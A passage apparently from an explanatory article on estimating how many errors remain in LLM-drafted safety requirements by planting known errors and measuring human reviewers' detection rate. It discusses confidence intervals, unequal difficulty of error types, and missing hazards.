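Suppose the reviewers find six of the ten planted errors and 12 real ones. Their detection rate for planted errors is 60%, so the draft probably contained about 12/0.6 = 20 real errors, and about eight remain. The team also needs to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected every requirement would find all ten planted errors.

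Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers find six, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, which would leave between two and 34 real errors undetected. If the engineer planted 40 errors and the reviewers found 24, the range would narrow to between four and 16. Teams could combine results from several drafts to get a better estimate without planting 40 errors in one. They could also replace some of the values Siddique had to assume in his model of AI-first review with such measurements.

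The method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. An engineer in a hurry might plant misplaced decimal points, while the LLM's own errors are plausible but wrong requirements. If reviewers find 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 12 real errors they found came from about 40, and about 28 remain rather than the eight that the method would estimate.

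Estimating each kind of error separately can expose part of this problem. Suppose five of the planted errors are misplaced attributes, which are listed as classes, and the other five are missing hazards, which the engineer created by deleting correct requirements. The reviewers find all five misplaced attributes but only one missing hazard. If the 12 real errors they find are nine misplaced attributes and three missing hazards, the separate estimates are that no misplaced attributes and 12 missing hazards remain. The combined estimate of eight remaining errors would have been too low and would have hidden that they were all missing hazards, the more dangerous kind.

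Seeding can also change how people review. Reviewers who know that a draft contains planted errors may look harder than usual, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. The measured detection rate may therefore be higher than on ordinary drafts, especially if the LLM makes few mistakes. Planting errors regularly, without telling reviewers which drafts contain them, would reduce the difference and might help keep reviewers alert.

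Missing hazards remain the hardest case. An engineer can delete the limit on repeated boluses to test whether reviewers notice, but only if somebody has already thought of that limit. The resulting estimate can't cover hazards that neither the LLM nor the engineer knows about.
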